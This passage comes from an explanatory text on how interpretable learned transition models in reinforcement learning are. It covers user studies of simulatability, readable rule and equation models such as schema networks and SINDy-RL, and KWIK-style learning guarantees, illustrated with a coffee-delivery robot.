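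The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted an equation to the resulting score, expressed as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2L − 0.5P − 3.4N − 4.5C

Here L is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation, and P is the number of operations. N is the number of operations that go beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sine, and C counts how often one of these applies directly to the result of another. The trolley formula, position + 0.1 × speed, has a length of 5 and two operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1 − 1 = 77.1. Adding another variable to the sum would add two symbols and lower the score by 0.9. Replacing the speed with its sine would add only one symbol but lower the score by 4.1.

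The equation is a rough guide. Virgolin and colleagues combined the answers on simulatability and decomposability, so the score does not measure simulatability alone. They had only 73 data points after grouping similar formulas, and the equation explained about half the variation in data left out of the fit. They recruited partly through research departments and an online mathematics forum, so their respondents may have been more comfortable with formulas than an office manager would be.

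Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes decision sets (lists of if–then rules) difficult for people. They wrote rules by hand about which meals and medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed 367 of them; most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

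Each new concept that participants had to work out added about six seconds to their response time, while each extra rule added only about one. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no clear effect. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when they spelled it out each time. In the coffee robot's trees, a designer could replace two tests with one by defining "ready to deliver" as having coffee and being in the office, but the engineer might then take longer.

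None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably raised accuracy too. Extra time still counts against a model under Lipton's definition, and an experiment that recorded only correct answers would not have measured it.

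### Asking people for predictions

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could simulate classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The researchers trained decision trees, logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum into a probability) and small neural networks on artificial data with two to five inputs. They asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no answer of one model of each type. For the regressions and networks, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and sum. They then had to say how the same model would answer if one input changed slightly, without blanks to fill in.

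Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said that they had tried to answer correctly. The numbers with correct answers were:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

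On the original input, participants did better than the 50% expected from guessing with all three models, and Slack and colleagues count this as support for the models' simulatability. But beating 50% is a low standard. If everyone who could not work out an answer guessed, and half of the guesses were right, only about 54% of participants worked out the answer for the tree, 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network, and Slack and colleagues conclude that networks are not simulatable when time is short. On the changed input, participants did no better than guessing with the networks.

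The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In their example of a decision tree, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32, or three per test plus two at the end. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only with the trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. But the only models of that size in the experiment were networks, so the type of model may have caused the difficulty, rather than the number of operations.

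By this count, a three-test tree takes 11 operations. A complete prediction for the coffee robot takes 6 × 11 = 66 operations plus five multiplications, or 71 in total, which is below 100. A ten-step rollout takes about 700. The comparison is loose because nobody has shown that a limit observed with networks applies to trees, but it agrees with the separate verdicts for one step and ten steps.

An experiment with a transition model would have to guard against people guessing that nothing changes, because most variables usually stay the same from one step to the next. "Deliver" affects only whether the user and the robot have coffee, so a person who copies the current state gets the other four variables right without looking at the model. Slack and colleagues chose their inputs so that people who gave the same answer before and after the input changed would be right only half of the time.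 With a transition model, the tester can choose cases in which more variables change, or compare the participants with a group that does not see the model.

People may also answer from common sense. Slack and colleagues used artificial data to prevent this, but in the umbrella example everybody already knows that umbrellas keep off rain. The mistaken tree in which carrying an umbrella makes the robot more likely to get wet would therefore be a good test case, because someone who says that the umbrella keeps the robot dry has failed to simulate the model.

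### Using a model that people can simulate

A person who can simulate a model can check its calculations. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how much small changes in the client's details would alter it. An engineer could similarly check whether the coffee robot's software had applied its trees correctly, or whether the robot would have chosen another plan on a dry day. The experiment with classifiers suggests that many people could check one small tree this way, but a plan requires many predictions.

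It is less clear that simulating a model helps people notice when its predictions are wrong. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. On typical apartments the predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

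Participants who saw the two-input model with its coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the coefficients of the eight-input model were the worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Participants guessed on a price scale, so the experiment measured how well they could estimate the output rather than whether they could calculate it exactly. Even so, an eight-term sum is short compared with a typical transition model.

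Being able to simulate the two-input model did not make people follow it more closely when it was right. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model priced one test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not.

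A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the strange apartment. They also suggest that people who had just worked out the model's inflated price may have used it as a starting point for their own estimate. People who saw no coefficients wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they simulated the model badly but may have judged the apartment better.

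These participants were members of the public trying to price apartments, not to find faults in a model. The researchers saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this fault to design the unusual apartments. This would have been harder with a black box. This suggests that an inspector should look for mistakes from the start and write down what ought to happen before working out what the model predicts.

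No published experiment appears to have asked people to calculate the predictions of a learned transition model, but researchers have studied related tasks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) studies whether explanations drawn from a world model help non-experts recognise why an agent failed. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues developed a structured procedure for reviewing an agent's decisions. They found that participants could use this procedure, with explanations based on the agent's model, to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

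The closest case is *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), in which five people inspected an agent that plays a strategy game. In the game, two players send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. A neural network predicts the state of the game 30 seconds ahead from the current state and both players' actions. To choose an action, the agent considers 20 of its own actions against 10 of its opponent's, then 5 against 3 from each resulting state. This produces a tree with 200 predicted states after one step and 3,000 after two. An interface let the five people open any branch of this tree and see the predicted states as diagrams.

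In about four hours, the inspectors found several predictions that broke the rules of the game. A damaged base regained health, troops appeared although their owner had no building that could produce them, and the predicted number of troops in one lane depended on what the players did in the other. The inspectors then wrote a script to check six games that the agent had lost for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of them, the agent had made this error shortly before losing.

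All five inspectors had helped build the system, and Lam and colleagues had no comparison group, so the case does not show how well other people would do. But it shows that people can find errors in a transition model without simulating the network's calculations. The inspectors could recognise an impossible prediction because the state consisted of things they understood, such as troops, buildings and the health of each base.

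## Testing whether each part of the model can be understood

The people who inspected the strategy-game agent understood its predicted states but not the calculations behind them. Lipton's definition of decomposability requires the calculations to have a meaning too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote an older version of this requirement from Michalski, who wanted each component of a learned description to be "directly interpretable in natural language". A tester can check for this by writing a plain sentence for each part of the model and comparing it with the environment.

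### Three passes through the coffee robot's model

It makes sense to go through the model in this order, because a parameter has no clear meaning if the inputs it applies to have none:

1. Inputs: can a person name each input and check its value in the world?
2. Parameters: does each number or branch correspond to a fact about the environment?
3. Intermediate calculations: does each result on the way to the prediction have a meaning?

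Anyone in the office can see whether the coffee robot has coffee and whether it is raining. Checking "the robot is wet" takes more care, because the tester has to know how much water counts as wet.

In the second pass, the tester writes a sentence for each leaf and branch of each tree. The 0.9 in the delivery tree becomes "nine out of ten deliveries in the office succeed", which the tester can check against the robot's log. Rain does not appear in the delivery tree, so the tree implies that rain makes no difference to deliveries, which the tester can check by comparing wet days with dry ones. The threshold that controlled the size of the trees is not part of the finished model, so the tester considers it when testing the learning procedure.

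The third pass checks the steps between the inputs and the prediction. After two questions in the delivery tree, the engineer knows that the user has no coffee and the robot has some, so this intermediate result is meaningful. The engineer then multiplies the probabilities from six trees. The products are meaningful only if the variables change independently. They don't in the office where a failed delivery leaves the coffee with the robot, so the calculation that combines the trees fails there, even though each tree passes by itself.

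Replacing the model's six variables with codes c₁ to c₆ would make the whole model simulatable but not decomposable, like the delivery tree with anonymous inputs. Its 24 trees and its predictions would stay the same, and so would any measure based on length and operations, such as Virgolin and colleagues' score. But nobody could tell by looking around the office whether c₄ is "yes", and the 0.9 would mean only that one code changes nine times out of ten.

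A list of what the codes stand for would restore the label, but it would help less if the codes mixed the variables. Suppose c₂ records whether the robot has coffee, and c₃ records whether the robot either has coffee or is in the office, but not both. Together, the codes contain the same information as the original two variables. But c₃ changes both when the robot moves and when it buys coffee, so a person who sees it change must also look at c₂ to know what happened.

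### Noisy deictic rules

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, describe a system that learns rules about actions with uncertain effects. They tested it in a simulation where a gripper stacks blocks of different sizes on a table. The gripper is unreliable, and stacks sometimes fall over. One of the learned rules concerns putting a block on top of block X when X is inside a stack:

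- Action: put the held block on X.
- References: Y is the top block of the stack, Z is the held block and T is the table.
- Context: Y is small.
- Outcomes:
  - 62%: Z lands on Y.
  - 12%: Z falls on the table.
  - 4%: Z and Y both end up on the table.
  - 22%: noise.

The references are "deictic", meaning they identify an object by its relation to the action instead of by name. If a description such as "the top block of the stack" fits no object or more than one, the rule does not apply. The context gives any further conditions. Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together, and everything it leaves out stays the same.

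Grouping changes in this way solves the problem that multiplication caused in the coffee robot example. A rule for "deliver" could have two outcomes: either the user has the coffee and the robot does not (probability 0.9), or nothing changes (probability 0.1). The engineer can read the probability of each complete result directly from the rule.

The inputs are understandable in the simulation. The main one is "on", which means that one object exerts a downward force on another. The system uses it to build further concepts, such as the height of a block or the top of a stack. It does not name these concepts, so Pasula and colleagues chose names such as "onclear" themselves. A person can still work out what each concept means, because its definition is ultimately built from "on". A robot in a real room would need a vision system to decide which objects are on which, and the researchers acknowledge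 that the simulator let them avoid that problem.

Most of the probabilities also have a plain meaning, but a reader can misinterpret them. In Pasula and colleagues' example of a rule for painting a block, there is an 80% chance that the block becomes painted and the gripper wet, and a 20% chance that nothing changes. If the block is already painted and the gripper already wet, both outcomes lead to the same state, so the probability of that state is 100%, even though the rule lists 20% beside "nothing changes".

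Noise covers results that are too rare or complicated to describe, such as the many ways a tall stack can collapse. The 22% in the stacking rule corresponds to a fact about the environment, namely how often something else happens, but the rule does not describe what that is. The system can therefore calculate only a lower bound on the probability of a next state:

P(s′ | s, a) ≥ p_min × P(noise) + the total probability of the outcomes that lead to s′

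When noise occurs, the model gives every possible state a tiny probability, p_min. The researchers set it to 0.0000001 in all their simulated blocks experiments. It describes nothing about the blocks, so it fails the second pass. Their planner also needed a value for noise, and they used 75% of the value of staying in the same state, which they call a guess.

These unclear parts were still useful. Pasula and colleagues rewarded the gripper for the average height of the blocks. Doing nothing earned 9.2, a person directing the gripper earned 16.2, and the full system came close to the person. Without noise outcomes, the system had to explain every accident, so it overfitted its data and earned about as much as doing nothing. A tester should report how much of each rule is noise, because a rule that is 95% noise is easy to read but explains very little.

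### Schema networks

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a model that learns a different kind of rule for Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The model describes the screen as a set of entities, which can be whole objects or parts of them. In the experiments, each pixel of an object was a separate entity. Every entity has the same list of yes/no attributes, such as whether it belongs to the ball or is at a certain position.

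A schema predicts one attribute, or a reward, from conditions on nearby entities and sometimes an action. For example, a schema might predict that a position will contain a paddle pixel if the position to its left contains one now and the player presses "right". The system learns schemas as templates, which it can apply to any entity at any position.

A schema becomes active if all its conditions hold, and an attribute becomes "yes" if at least one active schema predicts it. When the conditions are uncertain, the model multiplies their probabilities to find the chance that a schema is active. It then combines the schemas that predict the same attribute:

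P(attribute is yes) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If two schemas each have a 0.5 chance of being active, the attribute has a 0.75 chance of being "yes". Another rule keeps an object where it is if no schema predicts that it will move.

The parameters and calculations are easy to understand. Each parameter is 0 or 1, and a 1 means that the schema requires a certain condition. The intermediate results show whether all the conditions for a cause are present and whether at least one cause is present. The inputs are less intuitive. Kansky and colleagues assumed that a vision system would find the entities, and gave the model 53 labels for parts of objects, 30 of them for the paddle. An engineer can look up what each label means, but few people think of a paddle as 30 separate things.

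The simplicity of the parameters also depended on the game. Breakout's dynamics were deterministic. The learning method could not handle contradictory examples, in which the same situation leads to different results, so the researchers removed them from the data beforehand. The coffee robot's log would contain many such examples, because the same delivery sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

### Equations fitted to data

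Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) learns a transition model made of equations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (2022) explains that "sparse" refers to finding the fewest terms that still give an accurate model. An engineer chooses a library of candidate terms, such as position, speed and speed squared. The method fits a coefficient to each term by regression, deletes the terms with the smallest coefficients and refits the rest, repeating these steps until no more terms drop out.

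Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, used this method to learn the model in a Dyna-style agent. One of the tasks is to swing up a pole attached to a cart and keep it upright. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the learned equation for the cart's position was:

next position = 1.000 × position + 0.010 × speed

Every part of this has a meaning, since the coefficient of speed is the length of the time step. The equation for the pole is harder to read. If θ is the pole's angle from upright, ω its turning speed, x the cart's position and u the push on the cart, it is:

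next ω = 1.000ω + 0.148 sin θ − 0.142u cos θ + 0.005xu − 0.007x²u + 0.004xu cos θ

The term with sin θ describes how gravity pulls the pole further from upright, and the next one describes how a push on the cart tips the pole the other way. The last three terms make the effect of a push depend on the cart's position, which makes no physical sense if the track is uniform. At x = 3, within the limits Zolman and colleagues set for the learned model, these terms strengthen the effect of a push on an upright pole by about a quarter. They may fit chance patterns in the data or compensate for something missing from the library. Either way, they fail the second pass, but an engineer can see them and try fitting the equation without them.

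The latest version, *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025), covers five control problems. The agents needed 10 to 100 times fewer interactions with the original simulations than a common model-free method. In the largest problem, an agent controls jets of air on a wing to reduce the effect of a gust. Each step takes about 45 seconds in the original simulation and a few milliseconds in the learned model. Training with the learned model matched the model-free method's 185-hour result in 14 hours. In another problem, where the agent rotates a cylinder to reduce drag, the worst quarter of the 20 agents performed poorly.

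The equations get harder to read as the number of variables grows. With n variables, a library of all terms up to the second power has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 entries, which is 28 for six variables and 51,040 for the 318 air-speed readings around the wing. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) named this lack of scalability as a weakness of SINDy-RL. In the 2025 version, Zolman and colleagues address it by first combining the readings into fewer modes, which are weighted sums that capture the main patterns in the data.

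A mode combines several variables. An engineer can calculate its value from the sensors, but it may have no everyday name, so the wing model is much less likely than the cart model to pass the first test. A tester therefore has to judge each SINDy-RL model separately.

### Coefficients that change sign

Even when every input has a name, a coefficient can be misleading. Lipton's warning about the vaccination weight, whose sign depends on the other inputs, applies to transition models too. Suppose a person pushes a trolley up several ramps, pushing harder on the steeper ones, and a program records four steps:

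| Push | Slope | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 |

If the model includes both variables, regression finds an equation that fits all four steps exactly:

change in speed = push − 2 × slope

If the trolley has no slope sensor, regression on the push alone gives:

change in speed = 1 − 0.6 × push

According to the second equation, pushing harder slows the trolley down. The arithmetic is correct, because hard pushes in the data tended to coincide with steep ramps and falling speeds. But a planner using this equation to stop the trolley on a flat floor would push it harder.

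A related problem occurs when two of a model's inputs are almost the same. Suppose the trolley has two speed sensors, one on a wheel and one using a camera, and the time step is 0.1 seconds. In the first step, both sensors read 10 cm per second and the trolley moves 1.00 cm. In the second, the wheel sensor reads 10, the camera reads 10.1 and the trolley again moves 1.00 cm. The fitted coefficients are 0.1 for the wheel sensor and 0 for the camera. If the second movement had measured 1.02 cm, the coefficients would be −0.1 and 0.2.

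A difference of 0.02 cm changed the sign of one coefficient. Both models make the same prediction whenever the sensors agree, so a test on similar data would not distinguish them. If the camera failed and read 0 while the wheel sensor read 10, one model would predict that the robot moves 1 cm forwards and the other 1 cm backwards.

The cart and pole provide a real case. In the equation that Zolman and colleagues learned for the cart's speed, the push has this effect:

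0.063u + 0.032u cos²θ + 0.030u sin²θ

Because cos²θ + sin²θ always equals 1, adding 0.1 to the first coefficient and subtracting 0.1 from the other two changes no predictions. The coefficients would then be 0.163, −0.068 and −0.070. Only their combined effect is meaningful, and it is between 0.093 and 0.095 at every angle. The researchers knew that their library contained overlapping terms and left out a constant for that reason, but the terms that involve the push still overlapped.

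The simplest remedy is to remove the duplicates, by keeping only one speed sensor or combining the three terms for the push. Another is a ridge penalty, which Zolman and colleagues used when fitting their equations. It favours coefficients whose squares have a small sum. With two nearly identical speed sensors, it pulls both coefficients towards 0.05. This makes them stable, but each shows only half of the effect of speed.

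An engineer can also fit the model many times to different samples of the data and see how much each coefficient varies. Zolman and colleagues fitted 20 models this way and used the median of each coefficient. In the 2025 version, they use such a set to calculate how uncertain a prediction is. Checking this uncertainty does not replace checking the coefficients themselves, because errors in the coefficients can cancel out. This is why the two models of the trolley agree on most predictions.

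If the trolley has no slope sensor, none of these remedies helps, and the best solution is to collect different data. If the person pushed at random, regardless of the slope, the coefficient for the push would be close to 1 even without the sensor, given enough steps. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the agent chooses its own actions. Lipton noted that such agents can learn what their actions cause, although their experiments may have real consequences.

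Zolman and colleagues started the cart and pole task with 8,000 random steps. As an agent improves, its actions depend more on the state, and the correlations return. The researchers kept the random steps in the data and discarded older steps taken by the policy, so that the policy would not influence the model too much.

### Finding, editing and reusing parts

If a new carpet makes the coffee robot spill more often, the engineer can find the leaf for deliveries in the office and lower the probability of delivering without a spill from 0.9 to 0.7. A neural network would have no single number to change. Evidence that people benefit from being able to make such edits in practice is limited, and much of the work on rules is old.

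In the 2025 version of SINDy-RL, Zolman and colleagues plotted the learned dynamics of their first cart-and-pole model and could see that the point at which the pole balances was slightly off. They point out that an agent trained only in that model would have steered the pole to the wrong place. They corrected the fault by collecting more data rather than editing the equations. Earlier, Kansky and colleagues argued that separate causes make it easier to trace a wrong prediction to the parameters behind it, but they did not test this. Pasula and colleagues measured how well their rules predicted results and how much reward a planner earned with them, but did not test whether people could find mistakes in the rules.

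Some evidence suggests that people can improve a model by hand if they know what its parts mean. After each predicted step of the cart and pole, Zolman and colleagues adjust the predicted sine and cosine so that they describe a real angle, which they could not do if the inputs were unnamed codes. In an older experiment, Pasula and colleagues wrote concepts such as "height" and "top of the stack" by hand, and the system did about as well with these as with the concepts it had learned. In both cases, the people making the changes had designed the system. It would be more useful to know whether someone who had not, such as an office manager, could repair a rule.

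Editing one part can also affect others. In the office where a failed delivery leaves the coffee with the robot, an engineer who lowers the user's chance of getting coffee to 0.7 must also edit a different tree to raise the robot's chance of keeping it to 0.3. A noisy deictic rule keeps both changes in one place. However, if two rules apply to the same situation, the system of Pasula and colleagues uses neither and falls back on a default rule that predicts only "no change" or noise. Removing a condition from one rule could therefore disable another.

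The evidence for reuse is stronger, though it dates from before 2025. The coffee robot's trees refer to one particular user, so a second user would need new trees. A rule about delivering coffee to "the person at the desk" would cover both. Kansky and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by training schema networks on a small version of Breakout and then changing the game, without any further training. They compared the results with A3C, a model-free method that they had trained on the standard game and given the same information about objects. The average scores were:

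| Change to the game | Schema network | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle placed higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Target that moves when hit | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |

The schema networks did better each time, even though the researchers averaged all five of the schema networks' training runs and only the best two of A3C's. But A3C has no transition model and cannot plan, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of readable parts from the benefit of having a model at all. A neural transition model that described the same objects might also have done well.

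Pasula and colleagues more directly compared rules that apply to any object with rules that name particular objects. The general rules usually needed fewer examples to become accurate. The exception was an action in which drivers sometimes got lost while walking and ended up at a random neighbouring place. Each place had different neighbours, so rules that could name places eventually predicted the results better. An engineer therefore has to check that a new object behaves like the old ones before reusing a rule with it.

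## Testing whether the learning procedure is understood

The delivery tree contains the number 0.9 whether the coffee robot saw 10 deliveries or 10,000. Someone can understand the tree completely and still not know whether to trust that number, because its reliability depends on how the agent learned it. Algorithmic transparency in the learner sense concerns this procedure. An evaluator can test it with five questions:

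1. Does training converge, meaning that it settles on a result?
2. Is the result unique, or could the same data produce a different model?
3. How much data does the learner need to reach a given accuracy?
4. Does the learner identify the predictions for which it lacks data?
5. What happens when the agent retrains on new data?

Lipton raised the first, second and last of these when he discussed linear models. The other two matter especially in reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions determine the data it gets. A proof gives the strongest answer to any of these questions, but the evaluator still has to check that its assumptions hold for the agent being evaluated.

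### How much data the coffee robot needs

Suppose the designer has supplied the correct branches for all 24 trees, and the agent only has to fill in the probabilities at the leaves. For each leaf, the agent counts how often the variable became "yes" and divides that count by the number of times the leaf applied. This calculation always finishes, and the same log always gives the same probabilities, so the first two questions are easy to answer.

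Hoeffding's inequality answers the third. It limits the chance that the average of n independent yes/no samples, p̂, differs from the true probability p by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and solving for n gives:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives ln 40 / 0.02 = 184.4, so one leaf needs 185 samples. With 20 deliveries, the estimate is within about 0.3 of the true probability at the same confidence, by the same inequality.

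If each of the 192 leaves had a 5% chance of being wrong, nine or ten might be wrong. To get 95% confidence that all the leaves are right, the agent can divide the 5% equally among them, because the chance that at least one leaf is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. Each leaf then needs ln(2 × 192 / 0.05) / 0.02 = 447.3, or 448 samples. This is only 2.4 times as many as it would need if it were the only leaf, because the number of leaves appears inside the logarithm.

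Each step provides one sample for each of the six trees for the chosen action. Since a tree has up to eight leaves, the robot needs at least 8 × 448 = 3,584 steps with each action, or 14,336 in total. It will probably need more, because a leaf that applies only in the rain gets no samples on dry days. The full table would need 670 samples for each of its 256 rows, or 171,520 steps, to estimate all its probabilities with the same accuracy and confidence.

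When the engineer multiplies six probabilities to make a complete prediction, an error of 0.1 at each leaf can change the result by as much as 0.47. This happens if every true probability is 0.9 and every estimate is 1. To keep the error of the product within 0.1, each leaf must be accurate to about 0.017, which takes 33 times as many samples, or about 14,800 per leaf. Many leaves would need fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of samples needed when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

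All these numbers are valid only if the trees have the correct structure. Suppose deliveries actually succeed 95% of the time when the robot is dry and 65% when it is wet, but the delivery tree has no branch for wetness. If the robot is wet for one delivery in six, the estimate will approach 0.9 with more data, which is 0.25 too high whenever the robot is wet. The samples must also be independent. If somebody polishes the floor and the robot slips all afternoon, 50 deliveries from that afternoon will give a less reliable estimate than 50 spread over a month.

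### Learners that can return "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a framework for the fourth question, usually abbreviated to KWIK. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, a permitted error ε and a permitted chance of failure δ. One of the candidates is the true function.
2. The environment presents an input, such as a state and an action. It may choose inputs in the least helpful way possible.
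3. The learner either predicts the output or returns "I don't know".
4. Every prediction must be within ε of the true value. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must be at most δ.
5. After returning "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise, and can learn from it.
6. The number of times it returns "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound. Ideally, this bound is a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

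The accuracy requirement stops the learner from guessing, and the bound stops it from returning "I don't know" forever.

In the coffee robot's model, each leaf can return "I don't know" until it has 448 samples. A complete prediction uses six leaves, and the model returns "I don't know" if any of them does. Each "I don't know" from the model adds a sample to at least one unfinished leaf, so with 192 leaves the model can return it at most 192 × 448 = 86,016 times. Li and colleagues use the same construction for factored models in general, combining one small learner for each probability.

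They also show that an agent can fit its data perfectly and still never find a lower-cost path. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels through a network by one of three paths. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It first takes the middle path, where four links with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 each and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit these observations perfectly. With those weights, the estimated cost is 13 for the middle path and 14 for each of the others, so the agent would stay on the middle path forever, even though the top path actually costs 12.

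A KWIK learner identifies which costs the data determine. A link with features (0, 1, 1) must have a cost of 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between two feature vectors the agent has already seen. But no combination of the observed features gives (0, 0, 1), which occurs on the top path, so the learner returns "I don't know". If the agent provisionally assumes that this link has zero cost, it tries the top path next and discovers that this path has the lowest total cost. With three features and no noise, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most three times.

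The trolley with two speed sensors has the same problem. If the sensors always agreed in the data, any two coefficients that add up to 0.1 fit equally well. A KWIK learner could predict the movement when both sensors read 10, but would return "I don't know" if one read 10 and the other 0. Ordinary regression software may give an answer in both cases. For d features, Li and colleagues' bound on the number of "I don't know" answers rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it.

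The framework can also handle trees whose branches the agent has to find. Li and colleagues run a separate learner for each possible structure. The combined learner uses their predictions when they are close. Otherwise it returns "I don't know" and tracks each learner's errors until it can eliminate one. For a coffee robot with six variables, each depending on three of them, each tree has 20 possible sets of three. Each learner has to reach a quarter of the permitted error, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes 16 times as many samples. Chakraborty and Stone later developed a method that does not need to know in advance how many variables each variable depends on. Their guarantee applies to ergodic problems, in which the agent cannot get permanently stuck in one part of the environment.

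KWIK's main weakness is the assumption that the true function is among the candidates. Li and colleagues left open the case where it is not. For some kinds of function, avoiding all mistakes is also much harder than making only a few. Suppose an action works only if a certain combination of 40 yes/no variables holds. A learner that guesses "no" when uncertain can find the combination with at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to return "I don't know" about a million times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make some mistakes in exchange for returning "I don't know" less often. This might suit a coffee robot, whose mistakes usually waste no more than a cup of coffee.

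### Using ignorance to explore

Li and colleagues developed the framework partly to explain why some exploration methods work. One such method, Rmax, treats every unknown transition as if it led to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step. For the coffee robot, with a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose the robot has never tried to buy coffee in the office. Rmax assigns the attempt a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the known plan of carrying coffee from the café and delivering it has a value of 0.81, so the robot tries to buy coffee in the office. After enough failures, the model predicts that nothing will happen, and the planner stops choosing the action.

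The agent either follows a nearly optimal plan or soon reaches a transition it has not learned. Because the number of unlearned transitions is limited, the agent's policy can be much worse than the best one on only a limited number of steps. This guarantee does not rule out dangerous actions. For example, a robot that has not learned what happens at the top of a staircase would have reason to explore there. When mistakes could do serious harm, a designer can instead make the robot stop whenever its learned model outputs "I don't know".

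Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined Rmax with a KWIK learner that describes the world as objects. They tested the method, called DOORMAX, on Taxi, in which a taxi on a grid must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The model describes each situation with seven yes/no terms. Four record whether a wall is directly north, south, east or west of the taxi, and the other three record whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, whether it is at the destination and whether the passenger is in the taxi.

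Suppose the taxi moves east twice with the passenger inside. There is a wall to the north both times, but a wall to the west only the first time. DOORMAX compares the two situations and marks the western wall as irrelevant to moving east. It also compares possible descriptions of the effect. A move from column 2 to column 3 fits both "add 1 to the column" and "set the column to 3", but the next move, to column 4, contradicts the second description.

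Each term can become irrelevant only once per effect, which limits how often DOORMAX has to revise a rule. If there are n terms and an action can change an attribute in at most k ways, DOORMAX makes at most nk + k + 1 revisions for each type of effect. With seven terms and one possible change, the maximum is nine revisions.

However, this bound counts only steps on which something changes. Diuk and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the agent may see an exponential number of failed actions before the effect it needs to learn. Another algorithm guarantees a bound that includes failures, on the order of n^M, where M is the number of terms in a condition. DOORMAX often learns faster in practice, but this does not follow from its small bound alone.

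The researchers compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, which uses the same approach to exploration but predicts state variables instead of interactions between objects. They averaged 100 runs and counted the steps until the agent had learned the best policy for six test situations:

| Grid | States | DOORMAX | Factored Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 500 | 529 steps | 1,676 steps |
| 10 × 10 | 7,200 | 821 steps | 19,866 steps |

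The larger grid had over 14 times as many states, but DOORMAX needed only 55% more steps. Once it had learned that a wall to the north blocks the taxi, it could use this rule everywhere. Factored Rmax had to learn the effect of walls separately for different positions.

This comparison depends partly on what the designers supplied. They gave DOORMAX the concept of touching a wall and Factored Rmax a diagram of which variables depend on which. DOORMAX's advantage in computing time per step almost disappeared on the larger grid, where it took 294 milliseconds and Factored Rmax took 307.

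DOORMAX also learned to cross the first screen of the video game Pitfall in 94 actions, after exploring for 494. Like Taxi, Pitfall is deterministic, and the guarantee does not cover actions that sometimes fail. If an office robot once tried to deliver coffee and was left still holding it, DOORMAX would predict that delivering in the same situation never has any effect. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) later introduced an object-based method that can learn a wider range of tasks efficiently, also with proven bounds.

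### Least squares and neural networks

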